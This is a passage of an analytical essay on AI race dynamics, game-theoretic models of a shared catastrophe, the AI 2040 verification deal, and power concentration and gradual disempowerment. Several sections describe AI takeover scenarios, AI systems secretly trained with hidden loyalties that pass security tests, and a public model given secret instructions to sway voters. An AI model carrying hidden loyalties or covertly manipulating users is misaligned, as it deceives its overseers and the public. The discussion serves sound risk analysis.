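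A supporter of racing can answer that self-improving AI might turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this possibility but think such fast research would also make it more likely that humans lose control, in which case no country wins. Their argument makes a lead less attractive without showing that it is worthless, and it will not persuade a government that already trusts its own systems.

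Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no country is certain to race, and that each is more likely to race if the other does. In 2025 they saw little sign of a real race to AGI, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers let anyone download their models. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* similarly finds that AGI is less central to the thinking of China's leading developers, and that China treats AI as a means rather than an end. But this could change quickly, and outsiders might not notice at first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless.

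Supporters also say that fast progress helps safety, because researchers need advanced models to learn how to align them. But slower progress would give researchers the same models and more time to do safety work on each generation before the next one arrives. Tests are also of little use to a country if competition with other states keeps it from acting on a bad result.

Aligned AI would remove only one of the five dangers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. A small group could still use obedient AI to seize power, a frightened rival could start a war, a series of disruptions could add up to a collapse, and people could gradually hand over control to AI because their competitors were doing so. If each of the five independently had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23%.

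The paper expresses the argument as payoffs to a country, in which only the order of the numbers matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races, according to supporters | 4 | 2 |
| Country races, after the objections | 3 | 1 |

With the payoffs that supporters of racing assume, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone, because a lead may not bring domination, and the payoff when both race, because of the added danger. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But even with their lower payoffs, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

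Their case therefore depends on considerations not included in these numbers. One country's restraint may encourage the other's, and cooperation has other benefits, such as shared safety research. If these effects raised the payoff for mutual restraint to 4, holding back would be the best response to a rival that held back. They also mention in a footnote that a catastrophe might be much worse than losing to the rival. If the payoff when both race were −1, holding back would be better even against a rival that raced.

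### Two models of a shared catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that a worse catastrophe might deter nobody. In Tan's model, two states compete to deploy AGI. The first to do so pays a cost I and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a loss D. In the simplest version the loser of the race gets no share of the prize, so the expected payoffs are:

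- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

A state that waits suffers as much if its rival's system fails as it would if its own did, so the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines and cancels out when the state compares leading with following. Leading is therefore better whenever V is larger than I/π, however large D is.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the system is safe, deployment costs 10, and a catastrophe would cost each state 100. A state would rather lead than follow once the prize is worth more than 12.5, but it gains on average from deploying only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. In the range between these values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", states deploy even though they expect a net loss. If a catastrophe cost each state 1,000, they would still deploy once the prize was worth more than 12.5, but would gain on average only if it was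 worth more than 262.5. Nuclear deterrence is different because a country that does not attack can expect peace to continue.

The problem gets worse when a state believes it is more careful than its rival. If it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only 70%, it expects going first to reduce the damage by 10. This covers the whole cost of deployment, so the state would deploy a system worth almost nothing just to keep its rival from going first. The fictional chief executive had a similar reason for continuing with a model she distrusted.

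Tan suggests requiring states to post a deposit that they would forfeit if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D, since each state otherwise ignores the other's loss. Tan admits that nobody could pay this if D is the loss from global ruin, and no regulator has the authority to collect it from the United States and China. Sharing the prize seems more practical. In the example, guaranteeing the loser 40% would make both states wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together. Monitoring helps while a rival is still far from success, but near the end the weaker state might learn from it that it is about to lose and deploy an unsafe system in response.

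Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that self-interest can instead lead both states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, each state decides once whether to race or pause. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins, and none if a pausing state wins. When there is little uncertainty about who will win, two equally capable states each have a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice, but if only one races, its chance rises to 82%.

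A safe win is worth 1 and, between outright enemies, a safe loss is worth 0. A catastrophe is worth −C, so C measures how much worse it is than losing to the rival. The formulas in the paper's appendix give these results:

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, other races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
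| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Where either outcome can last, both states would prefer the pause, but each has to trust the other to keep to it. Doubling the uncertainty about who will win lowers the point at which two equal states can both pause from 1.6 to about 0.8, because cutting corners then gains them less. Making defeat less bad, so that the loser gets 30% of the value of winning, has almost the same effect. A government that thought defeat was as bad as extinction would set C at zero and race, while one that thought extinction was far worse would pause in all three cases.

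Both models allow a catastrophe of any size, but they reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about what waiting achieves. In Tan's main model, a state that waits leaves its rival to deploy an equally dangerous system. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, two states can wait together, the wait removes all the danger, and one of them still wins safely. Both assumptions are extreme, since a rival may be years away from having anything to deploy and no pause could guarantee a safe result.

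The models may also describe different moments. Cooperation can last in a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, but Tan explains that it covers the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's own model covers a race already under way. If so, governments are most likely to agree while neither is close to finishing the race.

Roussel and colleagues believe governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Part of their evidence is President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Their paper is not independent support for *Against racing to AGI*, because Dung is an author of both. Two of its other authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025.

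### The American lead and talk of a race

Estimates of the American lead vary with what is being measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the scenario, guesses that the United States is perhaps eight months ahead overall. These figures all leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released, so the true lead could be longer.

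China is ahead in much of what a country would need to turn AI into physical power, including, according to the same essay, electricity, batteries, industrial and humanoid robots, drones and most metals. If military strength still depends on making large numbers of weapons, a lead of a few months in software may not be decisive.

Critics have long worried that talk of a race could help start one. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that such talk could discourage careful discussion and increase tension even if no country was seriously racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Ó hÉigeartaigh found in 2025 that neither public rhetoric nor evidence about investment supported the view that China was racing to AGI. In the late 1950s, American politicians similarly warned of a "missile gap" and the United States built up its arsenal,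 but the Soviet Union later turned out to have been far behind.

Some of those who warned about China stood to gain. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI received a $249 million defence deal in 2022. Their warnings may still have been right. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how general concern about misuse of AI became concern about China in particular in 2021 and 2022. This is good evidence that the idea of a race spread in Washington, but it is much harder to show that this idea changed what Beijing did.

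### What happens after winning

A government that wants to win the AI race also needs to know what it would do after winning. The AI Futures Project looks for such gaps in a policy through scenario scrutiny, which means trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which the policy succeeds. If nobody can write one, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

One of the project's examples is the policy of beating China to AGI. Suppose the United States succeeds and has a year before China catches up. It could try to cripple Chinese AI projects by hacking them, but China would defend itself and might retaliate. It could bomb the data centres and risk a nuclear war. It could license its AGI to China, which would give away the advantage it raced for, or it could enjoy a year of rapid economic growth and then face a rival with AGI of its own. The scenario ends with lasting American dominance only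 if an attack works or if one year of progress puts the United States too far ahead for China to catch up. Supporters of racing can defend either possibility, but they need to choose one and explain why it is likely.

Passing this test does not prove that a policy will work, and the project admits that writing a scenario can make people too confident in it. A reader also objected that governments do not always follow their interests, citing Trump's tariffs.

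### A deal in 2029

*AI 2040* applies the scenario method to its authors' own proposal, Plan A. It starts with technology and a rivalry much like those in *AI 2027*, changes what governments do, and follows the results. In 2029 the United States and China agree to avoid a reckless race, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains that the American government makes only good decisions because the authors stipulate it. Other governments follow their own interests. China signs because it shares many American fears and would benefit from an enforced tie, since it is losing the race.

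The agreement is meant to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them, so the two governments can license every sale and send inspectors. They trace existing chips through customer records and data centres' heavy electricity use. The authors expect this to find 98.5% of them. Both countries move these chips to data centres that the other can inspect, where monitoring equipment shows what the chips are doing.

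Alexander thinks this equipment would take one or two years to develop. The scenario originally had the two countries pause before much of the necessary technology existed. Scenario scrutiny exposed this problem, and the revised version adds an earlier crash programme to build the technology.

Some work on verification has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's pilot system, which records network traffic on a rack of AI chips so that inspectors can check a calculation by rerunning it. Another company, Lucid Computing, has a government-funded team that tries to defeat its monitoring equipment and publishes the results, including failures. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) considers verification workable for some agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile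 devices such as weapons. Governments might therefore agree on rules for data centres and still compete over military AI.

Plan A also makes all AI research public, which lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. This outcome resembles the case in Gan's model where companies slow down because none can gain a private advantage. Publishing the research would also let outsiders see what developers are building. But a commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* pointed out that publishing everything conflicts with efforts to protect research from hackers, and that nobody can undo it.

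The two governments set a limit on how capable AI may become and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is roughly as capable as the most brilliant people. They keep these systems in heavily guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment, while other AIs and human monitors watch for signs of misbehaviour. Even during this slowdown, life would change faster than at any time in history. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo about the scenario, report that the economy roughly doubles every year and that only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

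### Threatening each other's computers

Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction to discourage cheating. Each country can destroy the other's AI computing power, but would lose its own in return. Without a safeguard like this, a long slowdown could leave both countries with huge stocks of chips, which could let them race faster than before if the deal collapsed.

A related proposal, mutually assured AI malfunction, relies on deterrence instead of a treaty. Countries would sabotage any project that seemed close to superintelligence, and the threat of sabotage would discourage everyone from starting one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but could also lead to war. If developers became good at stopping hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left. Deterrence would also fail if a government did not believe the threat, or mistakenly thought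 a rival had begun a forbidden project.

The essay *Is it Actually a Deal?* finds a similar weakness in Plan A. Nuclear powers have radar stations that can detect a missile launch, and each side knows the other has them. But warning of an AI takeover would probably come from experts who disagreed with each other. A country might also destroy everyone's computers to gain an advantage unrelated to a takeover, for instance because its own economy depended on them less.

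### Four other plans

*AI 2040* compares its proposal with four alternatives, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The last column of the table is an inference from how each plan works, except for the decade in Plan A.

| Plan | What the United States does | Extra time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Slows down together with China | About ten years |
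| B | Sabotages rival projects | As long as the sabotage works |
| C | Uses up its lead on safety | The length of the lead |
| D | Races to superintelligence | Almost none |
| S | Shuts development down | As long as the shutdown lasts |

Plan C looks weak at present. If China is three to eight months behind and other American companies are closer still, the leading company has very little time before its rivals catch up. The authors have some sympathy for Plan S but think it would be unstable and hard to win support for. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefers Plan S. He expects people and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers, but thinks trying Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down.

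Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of *AI 2040*, had earlier proposed a set of plans in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes an effort. These figures are one researcher's judgement, but they imply that institutions and political will would change the risk about tenfold. Greenblatt still recommended concentrating on Plans C and D, which need much less cooperation from governments.

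In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) says that nobody has publicly worked through a competing proposal as a scenario in nearly as much depth as Plan A. Larsen says this makes the plans hard to compare and asks for more such scenarios.

### How the deal could decay

Alexander expects the agreement to last for a limited time. The United States and Russia kept their nuclear arms treaties going for a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If the United States and China do not use the time well, they could be back where they started when their agreement ends.

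China might also build a dangerous military AI in secret, using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors fail to find. The authors estimate that it would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage this way. The estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halved every year, 1.5% of today's chips could do in about six years what all of them can do now. Public research would help the secret project, and the scenario describes one new training method as potentially "a huge gift" to any such project.

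Cheaper training would eventually make inspections ineffective, because a university's computers might be enough to build a dangerous system. Governments could slow this trend, but stopping it might require authoritarian measures or slower economic growth. Over the next five years, Alexander worries more about AI than about nuclear war or engineered pandemics, but a long delay in AI development would leave people facing those other dangers without the help of better AI.

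Plan A therefore needs alignment research to succeed within a decade or two. As Mowshowitz notes, alignment has to be hard enough to make the agreement necessary but easy enough to solve before the agreement collapses. *AI 2040* is only a partial test of how much institutions matter because, like the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, it assumes that researchers can solve alignment in the extra time.

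### Who would sign it

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the American and Chinese governments could agree on terms. Plan A attracts China by offering access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Inspections could verify compliance, but they would not settle which country should be ahead.

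China may also feel no need for a deal. *Is it Actually a Deal?* describes it as a confident, rising power that might catch up on its own or might not see a few months' gap as a threat. One of the scenario's authors replied that the side falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal, so the United States would become keener if China caught up. The reply does not fully answer the objection, because both countries have to want the deal at the same time. They might if each thought it could lose, which is more likely when the race is close.

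The agreement also has no clear procedure for settling disputes. In the story, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The President and Xi Jinping threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The essay's author thinks governments would be reluctant to give each other such power over their economies without better rules. The scenario's author answered that even loosely organised bargaining with open research would improve on the present situation, and invited suggestions for something better.

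Other critics think the plan would be undesirable even if it succeeded. To check what chips are doing, inspectors need physical access to nearly everything people ask AI systems to do. *Is it Actually a Deal?* reports that the plan lets ordinary users run AI on the equivalent of at most 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips with a guarantee that nobody keeps their data. The limit without that guarantee is the equivalent of 100 billion chips. If both limits were reached, about one-millionth of the computing power would have the guarantee. The technologist Ramez Naam accepts that the authors have anti-authoritarian intentions but calls their proposals "profoundly authoritarian". The scenario's author replied that a race would leave even more power in fewer hands, and said Plan A could still work with much more privacy.

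A reader of the post that launched *AI 2040* argued that a government frightened enough to sign this agreement might nationalise the AI companies instead. The reader found no such plan among the alternatives, although many voters dislike these companies, and nationalising them could give officials more control and would be easy to explain in an election.

Many of these disagreements depend on how soon superintelligence might arrive. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario so implausible that he hardly knows where to begin. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure and suggests a bargain between people who do and don't expect superintelligence soon. They would agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, and become more open to a slowdown if enough of these signs appeared by a certain date. Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but doubts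 anyone would keep to it, because people have already ignored several developments they once considered obvious red lines.

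## Failures that remain when the systems obey

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people cannot leave every other problem for aligned superintelligence to solve, because some problems will arrive before it does and some solutions, such as agreements to share power, may be possible only before anyone has it. The paper also lists a takeover by whoever controls the AI as a separate danger from a takeover by the AI itself. Many people who expect superintelligence think instead that the main danger would be over if researchers learned to align AI in time, as they do in *AI 2040* and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and that people could then ask aligned AI to solve whatever problems were left.

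Scenarios in which alignment succeeds help show how much institutions matter, because an AI with aims of its own can't be the cause of the bad outcomes. In some, a few people use obedient AI to seize power. In others, most people slowly lose influence as companies and governments stop needing them.

### Whose orders

In the slowdown ending, the American project has AI that might soon follow human orders reliably, but it is unclear whose. The document of goals and rules used to train the AI is vague about this, though it seems to put the company's leaders at the top. A few of the people in charge start to fantasise about taking over the world. A small group of executives and security staff could secretly train the AI to be loyal to them. It would still appear to obey the company and the government while both came to depend on it.

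Nobody tries this, because some of the people who could are too decent and others fear that their allies or the AI would betray them. The project's return to models that reason in English also makes hidden loyalties easier to detect.

*AI 2027* also describes how each side could justify acting first. Executives might tell themselves that the President will soon order the AIs to be loyal to him personally, and the President might tell himself that nobody voted for the executives. This competitive pressure can affect people who don't want power for its own sake. The people who run a merged project could therefore end up racing each other, even if the merger stopped the race between their companies.

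The Oversight Committee, which now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, responds with new rules. The whole committee must approve any change to the AI's goals. The AI must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of later models. Every member can read the project's conversations with the superintelligent AI, so nobody can secretly use it to plot. These rules protect the members from each other, but they stop protecting everyone else if the members agree to act together.

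In the 2028 election, the committee gives both parties equal access to the AI, although few of its members support the opposition. It does so partly out of idealism and partly because some members might otherwise go to the press. The public gets a smaller superhuman model with secret instructions to make people feel better about AI. When voters ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President describes the committee only vaguely, and he wins easily. The two campaigns compete on fairly equal terms, but voters do not know who holds most of the power.

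An appendix to *AI 2027* argues that this arrangement cannot last. People would eventually demand that the committee hand its power to democratic institutions. The committee would then have to agree or use the AI to end democracy. The appendix treats both outcomes as plausible. Members who favour democracy could alert Congress, and a divided committee could not turn all the AIs against democracy. But other members might have no scruples, or might fear that a more open government would uncover their past crimes, and a superintelligence could offer them a plan that is very unlikely to fail. So even the hopeful ending depends on the character of 10 to 20 people.

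### Why rulers have needed other people

A group like this would be more dangerous than plotters in the past. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone seizing a country has needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and ordinary staff. Those people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

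If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, people plotting a coup no longer have to persuade them to help. A head of government could replace them with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into military robots, which would pass every security test and carry out a coup after the army deployed them. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use its help with weapons, hacking, persuasion and strategy until they were strong enough to take over. Davidson and colleagues think a single person might be able to seize power, even in an established democracy.

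In *AI 2027*, the plotters hold back from a coup partly because they fear the AI will turn on them, so better alignment could make a coup more tempting. But the scenario's appendix on power grabs argues that developers who could align AI to particular people could very likely also align it to the law. Military AI could then refuse to help with a coup. In a genuine constitutional crisis, it could follow its best reading of the law or leave matters to human soldiers.

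Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies make and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, check their models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several parties. They also recommend that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A company that corrupted its own robots would then control only part of the army. That might still be enough for a coup, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while everyone else stood by, so the other suppliers' robots would have to defend the government.

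The main weakness of these safeguards is that they depend on the people they are meant to restrain. A company's leaders write its AI's rules and usually choose who checks them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assigns planning for internal power grabs to one of the project's own divisions, which also handles foreign threats. That division might stop a rogue engineer, but probably not the head of the project. Outside checks would be easier to agree on early, before anyone knows who would gain from not having them.

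### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control of their societies without any plot or sudden jump in AI's abilities. The paper examines the economy, culture and the state, which people steer deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. But these systems also serve people because they need people in order to work, and this dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

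In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, much of that money will go elsewhere. A company that kept its human staff out of loyalty would lose business to one that did not. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would speed up the change even before AI could do those jobs well.

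Culture has depended on people to spread it, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems write, choose and pass on much of what people read, ideas could spread without benefiting anyone. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and some other companies' models now slip into the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The example is fairly weak because people did much of the spreading and the harm was small.

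States have needed taxpayers, soldiers, officials and a public that mostly obeys the law without being forced. Rulers extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. AI could do much of the work these people do, and automated surveillance could help a government stop protests before they begin.

In the milder version of this future, people become richer but make fewer of the decisions that matter. In the severe version, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. Elections and public offices could survive such a loss, so their existence would not prove that people were still in control.

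The process might start while most people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. A lawyer who adopts her AI assistant's judgements without much thought may finish more cases than a colleague who thinks each case through, but her work reflects her own values less. If clients prefer the faster lawyer, her colleague will have to work the same way.

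### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

Automation could change a government's incentives by changing who funds it. In a hypothetical country, the government starts with revenue of 100, of which 80 comes from taxes on people's work. After automation, its revenue is 500, but only 10 comes from people's work, and AI companies pay most of the rest.

| | Before automation | After automation |
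|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue from people's work | 80% | 2% |
| Revenue lost if repression cuts people's output by a tenth | 8% | 0.2% |
| Revenue lost during a general strike | 80% | 2% |

After automation, a government could close universities and jail its critics with little of the damage to its finances that this would have done before. It could also afford a generous basic income, which might leave most people better off than ever but dependent on the government for their living. They could no longer put much pressure on the government by refusing to work, and it could pressure them by stopping their payments.

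Redistribution makes up for people's lost wages, but it leaves them more dependent on the state just as the state needs them less. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing the use of AI before governments lose their reason to help displaced workers. The money would be useful, but it would not depend on citizens' work, so the tax would need to come with firm limits on the government that collects it.

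The country still holds elections, and a government that cut the basic income would probably lose the next one. But if the government postponed the vote, a strike would do it little harm, and its soldiers might be machines. The country would then have lost a protection that Davidson and colleagues worry about losing, the government's need for its people's cooperation. This could happen without anyone planning a coup, and it would make a later coup easier.

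### Production that nobody steers

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells three versions of one story, which differ in whether companies automate their managers or their engineers first and whether banks fall behind or automate too. In every version, the automated companies end up trading mostly with each other in a "production web" that needs nothing from people. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, and lawyers struggle to prove harm because goods are so cheap. Eventually the companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

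Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and it matters little who leads. In the stories, competition keeps automation going in a similar way. A company that automates slowly falls behind, and countries with strict rules relax them or lose importance, so replacing one chief executive or fixing one company's AI would change little. This is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for a structural cause, and Critch cites their work. He thinks people would probably need both AI systems that care about human survival and a way to reduce the competitive pressure.

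The stories are less convincing as examples of what obedient AI would do. The companies' real objectives are opaque products of training, which sounds like ordinary misalignment. An AI chief executive that served its shareholders would presumably tell them that their drinking water was running out and spend some of the profits on securing more. A defender could answer that the board had told the AI to stop consulting it, because consultation was slow and rival boards had given it up. Each board might have preferred that all the boards still be consulted, so this would be an incentive failure.

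That reply explains how owners could lose track of their companies, but not really why they would all carry on once they were short of water, unless the AI had stopped obeying them or they could not agree on how to stop. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that people gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. This is one person's judgement, and an unusually high one for this kind of process.

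### Whether ownership, law and votes would be enough

Retired people are a good reason to doubt that influence depends on work. Most of them earn no wages, yet governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. They also own property, and everyone could in principle live on shares in AI companies. But today's pensioners have the support of workers who expect to retire themselves and whom the state still needs. If hardly anyone worked, people would have to keep their votes and property without that support.

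Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would be enough. They cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, so the example is better evidence that owners can lose influence than that they would end up poor.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more hopeful about politics. It proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents. In response to the objection that these corporations would accumulate wealth and speed up human disempowerment, it argues that the gains from automation will go somewhere with or without them, that governments can redistribute those gains, and that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

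In a formal model, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) finds that laws would protect people if the laws still bound the AI after people had lost their leverage. Trade would not, because the AI gains less from it as it becomes less dependent on people. The cost of a conflict also deters the AI, but this is enough only while that cost plus the AI's remaining dependence exceeds the share of resources people need. For example, if people need 10% of resources, a dependence worth 7% and a conflict cost of 5% would keep them safe, but a fall in dependence to 2% would not leave enough to protect them. The model also covers obedient AI, in which case the people who control the AI take its place in the model, and the result depends partly on how much they care about everyone else.

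They might not have to care very much. If the economy grew twentyfold and the population stayed the same, giving everyone today's average income would take 5% of output. A country that spent this much on its people might not fall far behind its competitors either. Suppose two countries could each double their economies every year by reinvesting everything, but one grows by only 95% a year because it spends the difference on its people. After ten years, its economy would still be 78% as large as the other's. But if AI companies had driven up the price of land and energy, today's income might no longer buy today's standard of living.

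People could also use obedient AI to anticipate harm. A voter could ask her assistant whether a proposed law would weaken her influence, and millions of assistants could help their users organise. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that argue for people's interests and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. But knowing about a danger does not remove the incentive to carry on. The companies in Gan's model know the danger and race anyway. The assistant's maker might also limit what it tells people. In *AI 2027*'s hopeful ending, everyone has a superintelligent adviser that tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics".

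The history of oil-rich countries gives mixed evidence on whether rulers who need few taxes become less answerable to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue, to show that this can happen. The token tax paper goes further and describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. This is badly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have shared a good deal of their oil wealth with citizens while allowing them little political power. Norway has been democratic throughout its time as an oil producer. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals was not associated with more authoritarian government.

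Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth if they are there first. A government's source of income therefore does not determine how it treats its citizens. But every oil state has still needed its people. Norway needs workers and taxpayers, and Saudi Arabia needs human soldiers. We therefore cannot learn from oil states how a government would treat citizens it did not need for anything.

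Voters might also stop the process while they still had leverage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. Mass unemployment could well interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues answer that if some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies might be those whose people had the least influence. Their argument relies on rivalry between states and would be much weaker if states could agree on limits. The argument is also more convincing about a loss of influence than about poverty or extinction, which require those in control to neglect people even when helping them would cost little.

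### Fewer racers or more hands on the controls

Some remedies for racing make these problems worse. In Gan's model, going from three companies to two reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. In *AI 2027*, the President merges the American companies partly to protect their lead over China. But with fewer companies, fewer people control powerful AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* instead recommends spreading data centres and chip supply chains across democratic countries and making frontier AI available to many parties.

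Whether a catastrophe or a power grab is the greater danger depends largely on how hard alignment is. Suppose the two would be equally bad, and that with three companies, the chance of a power grab is 5% if a catastrophe is avoided. With Gan's figures, moving to two companies would be worthwhile unless it raised that chance to about 50%. But if the risk of catastrophe were only 10% with three companies and 6% with two, raising the chance of a power grab to 9% would cancel the benefit. People who expect alignment to be fairly easy therefore have more reason to oppose a merger.

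A common rule could slow companies down without merging them. *AI 2040* uses this approach, and Rodriguez and Cox describe its aim as spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. But critics already find its inspections authoritarian, so whoever enforced the rule would need outside checks too. And if more people had access to the most capable models, some of them might use the models to cause harm.

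If governments merge AI projects, they can still divide control of the combined project. Courts, legislators from several parties and outside auditors could share the power to approve changes to the AI's rules. The best time to insist on this would be before the merger, while its organisers still need other people's consent. In *AI 2027*, the trailing companies' leaders briefly have the leverage to demand such safeguards in return for their cooperation.

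## Is the emphasis on institutions right?

When a few people use obedient AI to seize power, nobody can blame the AI. Most scenarios of fast progress are harder to judge, because they combine a system that its makers do not understand with makers who are in too much of a hurry to learn more about it. Writers who emphasise the hurry, and the governments that fail to restrain it, rely on an argument that goes roughly like this:

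1. Making powerful AI safe takes time and effort.
2. Rivalry and weak oversight take away both.
3. People can change institutions sooner than they can solve the technical problem.
4. So institutions are where the risk is best located.

### How well the premises hold up

Few people dispute that safety takes time and effort, but extra time would make little difference if alignment is so easy that even a rushed company would get it right, or so hard that no realistic delay would be long enough. Alignment might also be unnecessary. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". But someone would still have to restrict what a system can access and check what it does, and a company in a hurry can skimp on both.

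Rivalry and weak oversight have undermined safety in some industries more than in others. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list industries where companies once competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation. The companies could leave other people to bear the consequences of accidents, and they stopped competing this way once regulation shifted those consequences onto them. Among makers of self-driving cars, caution has even been an advantage. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, pulled ahead. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

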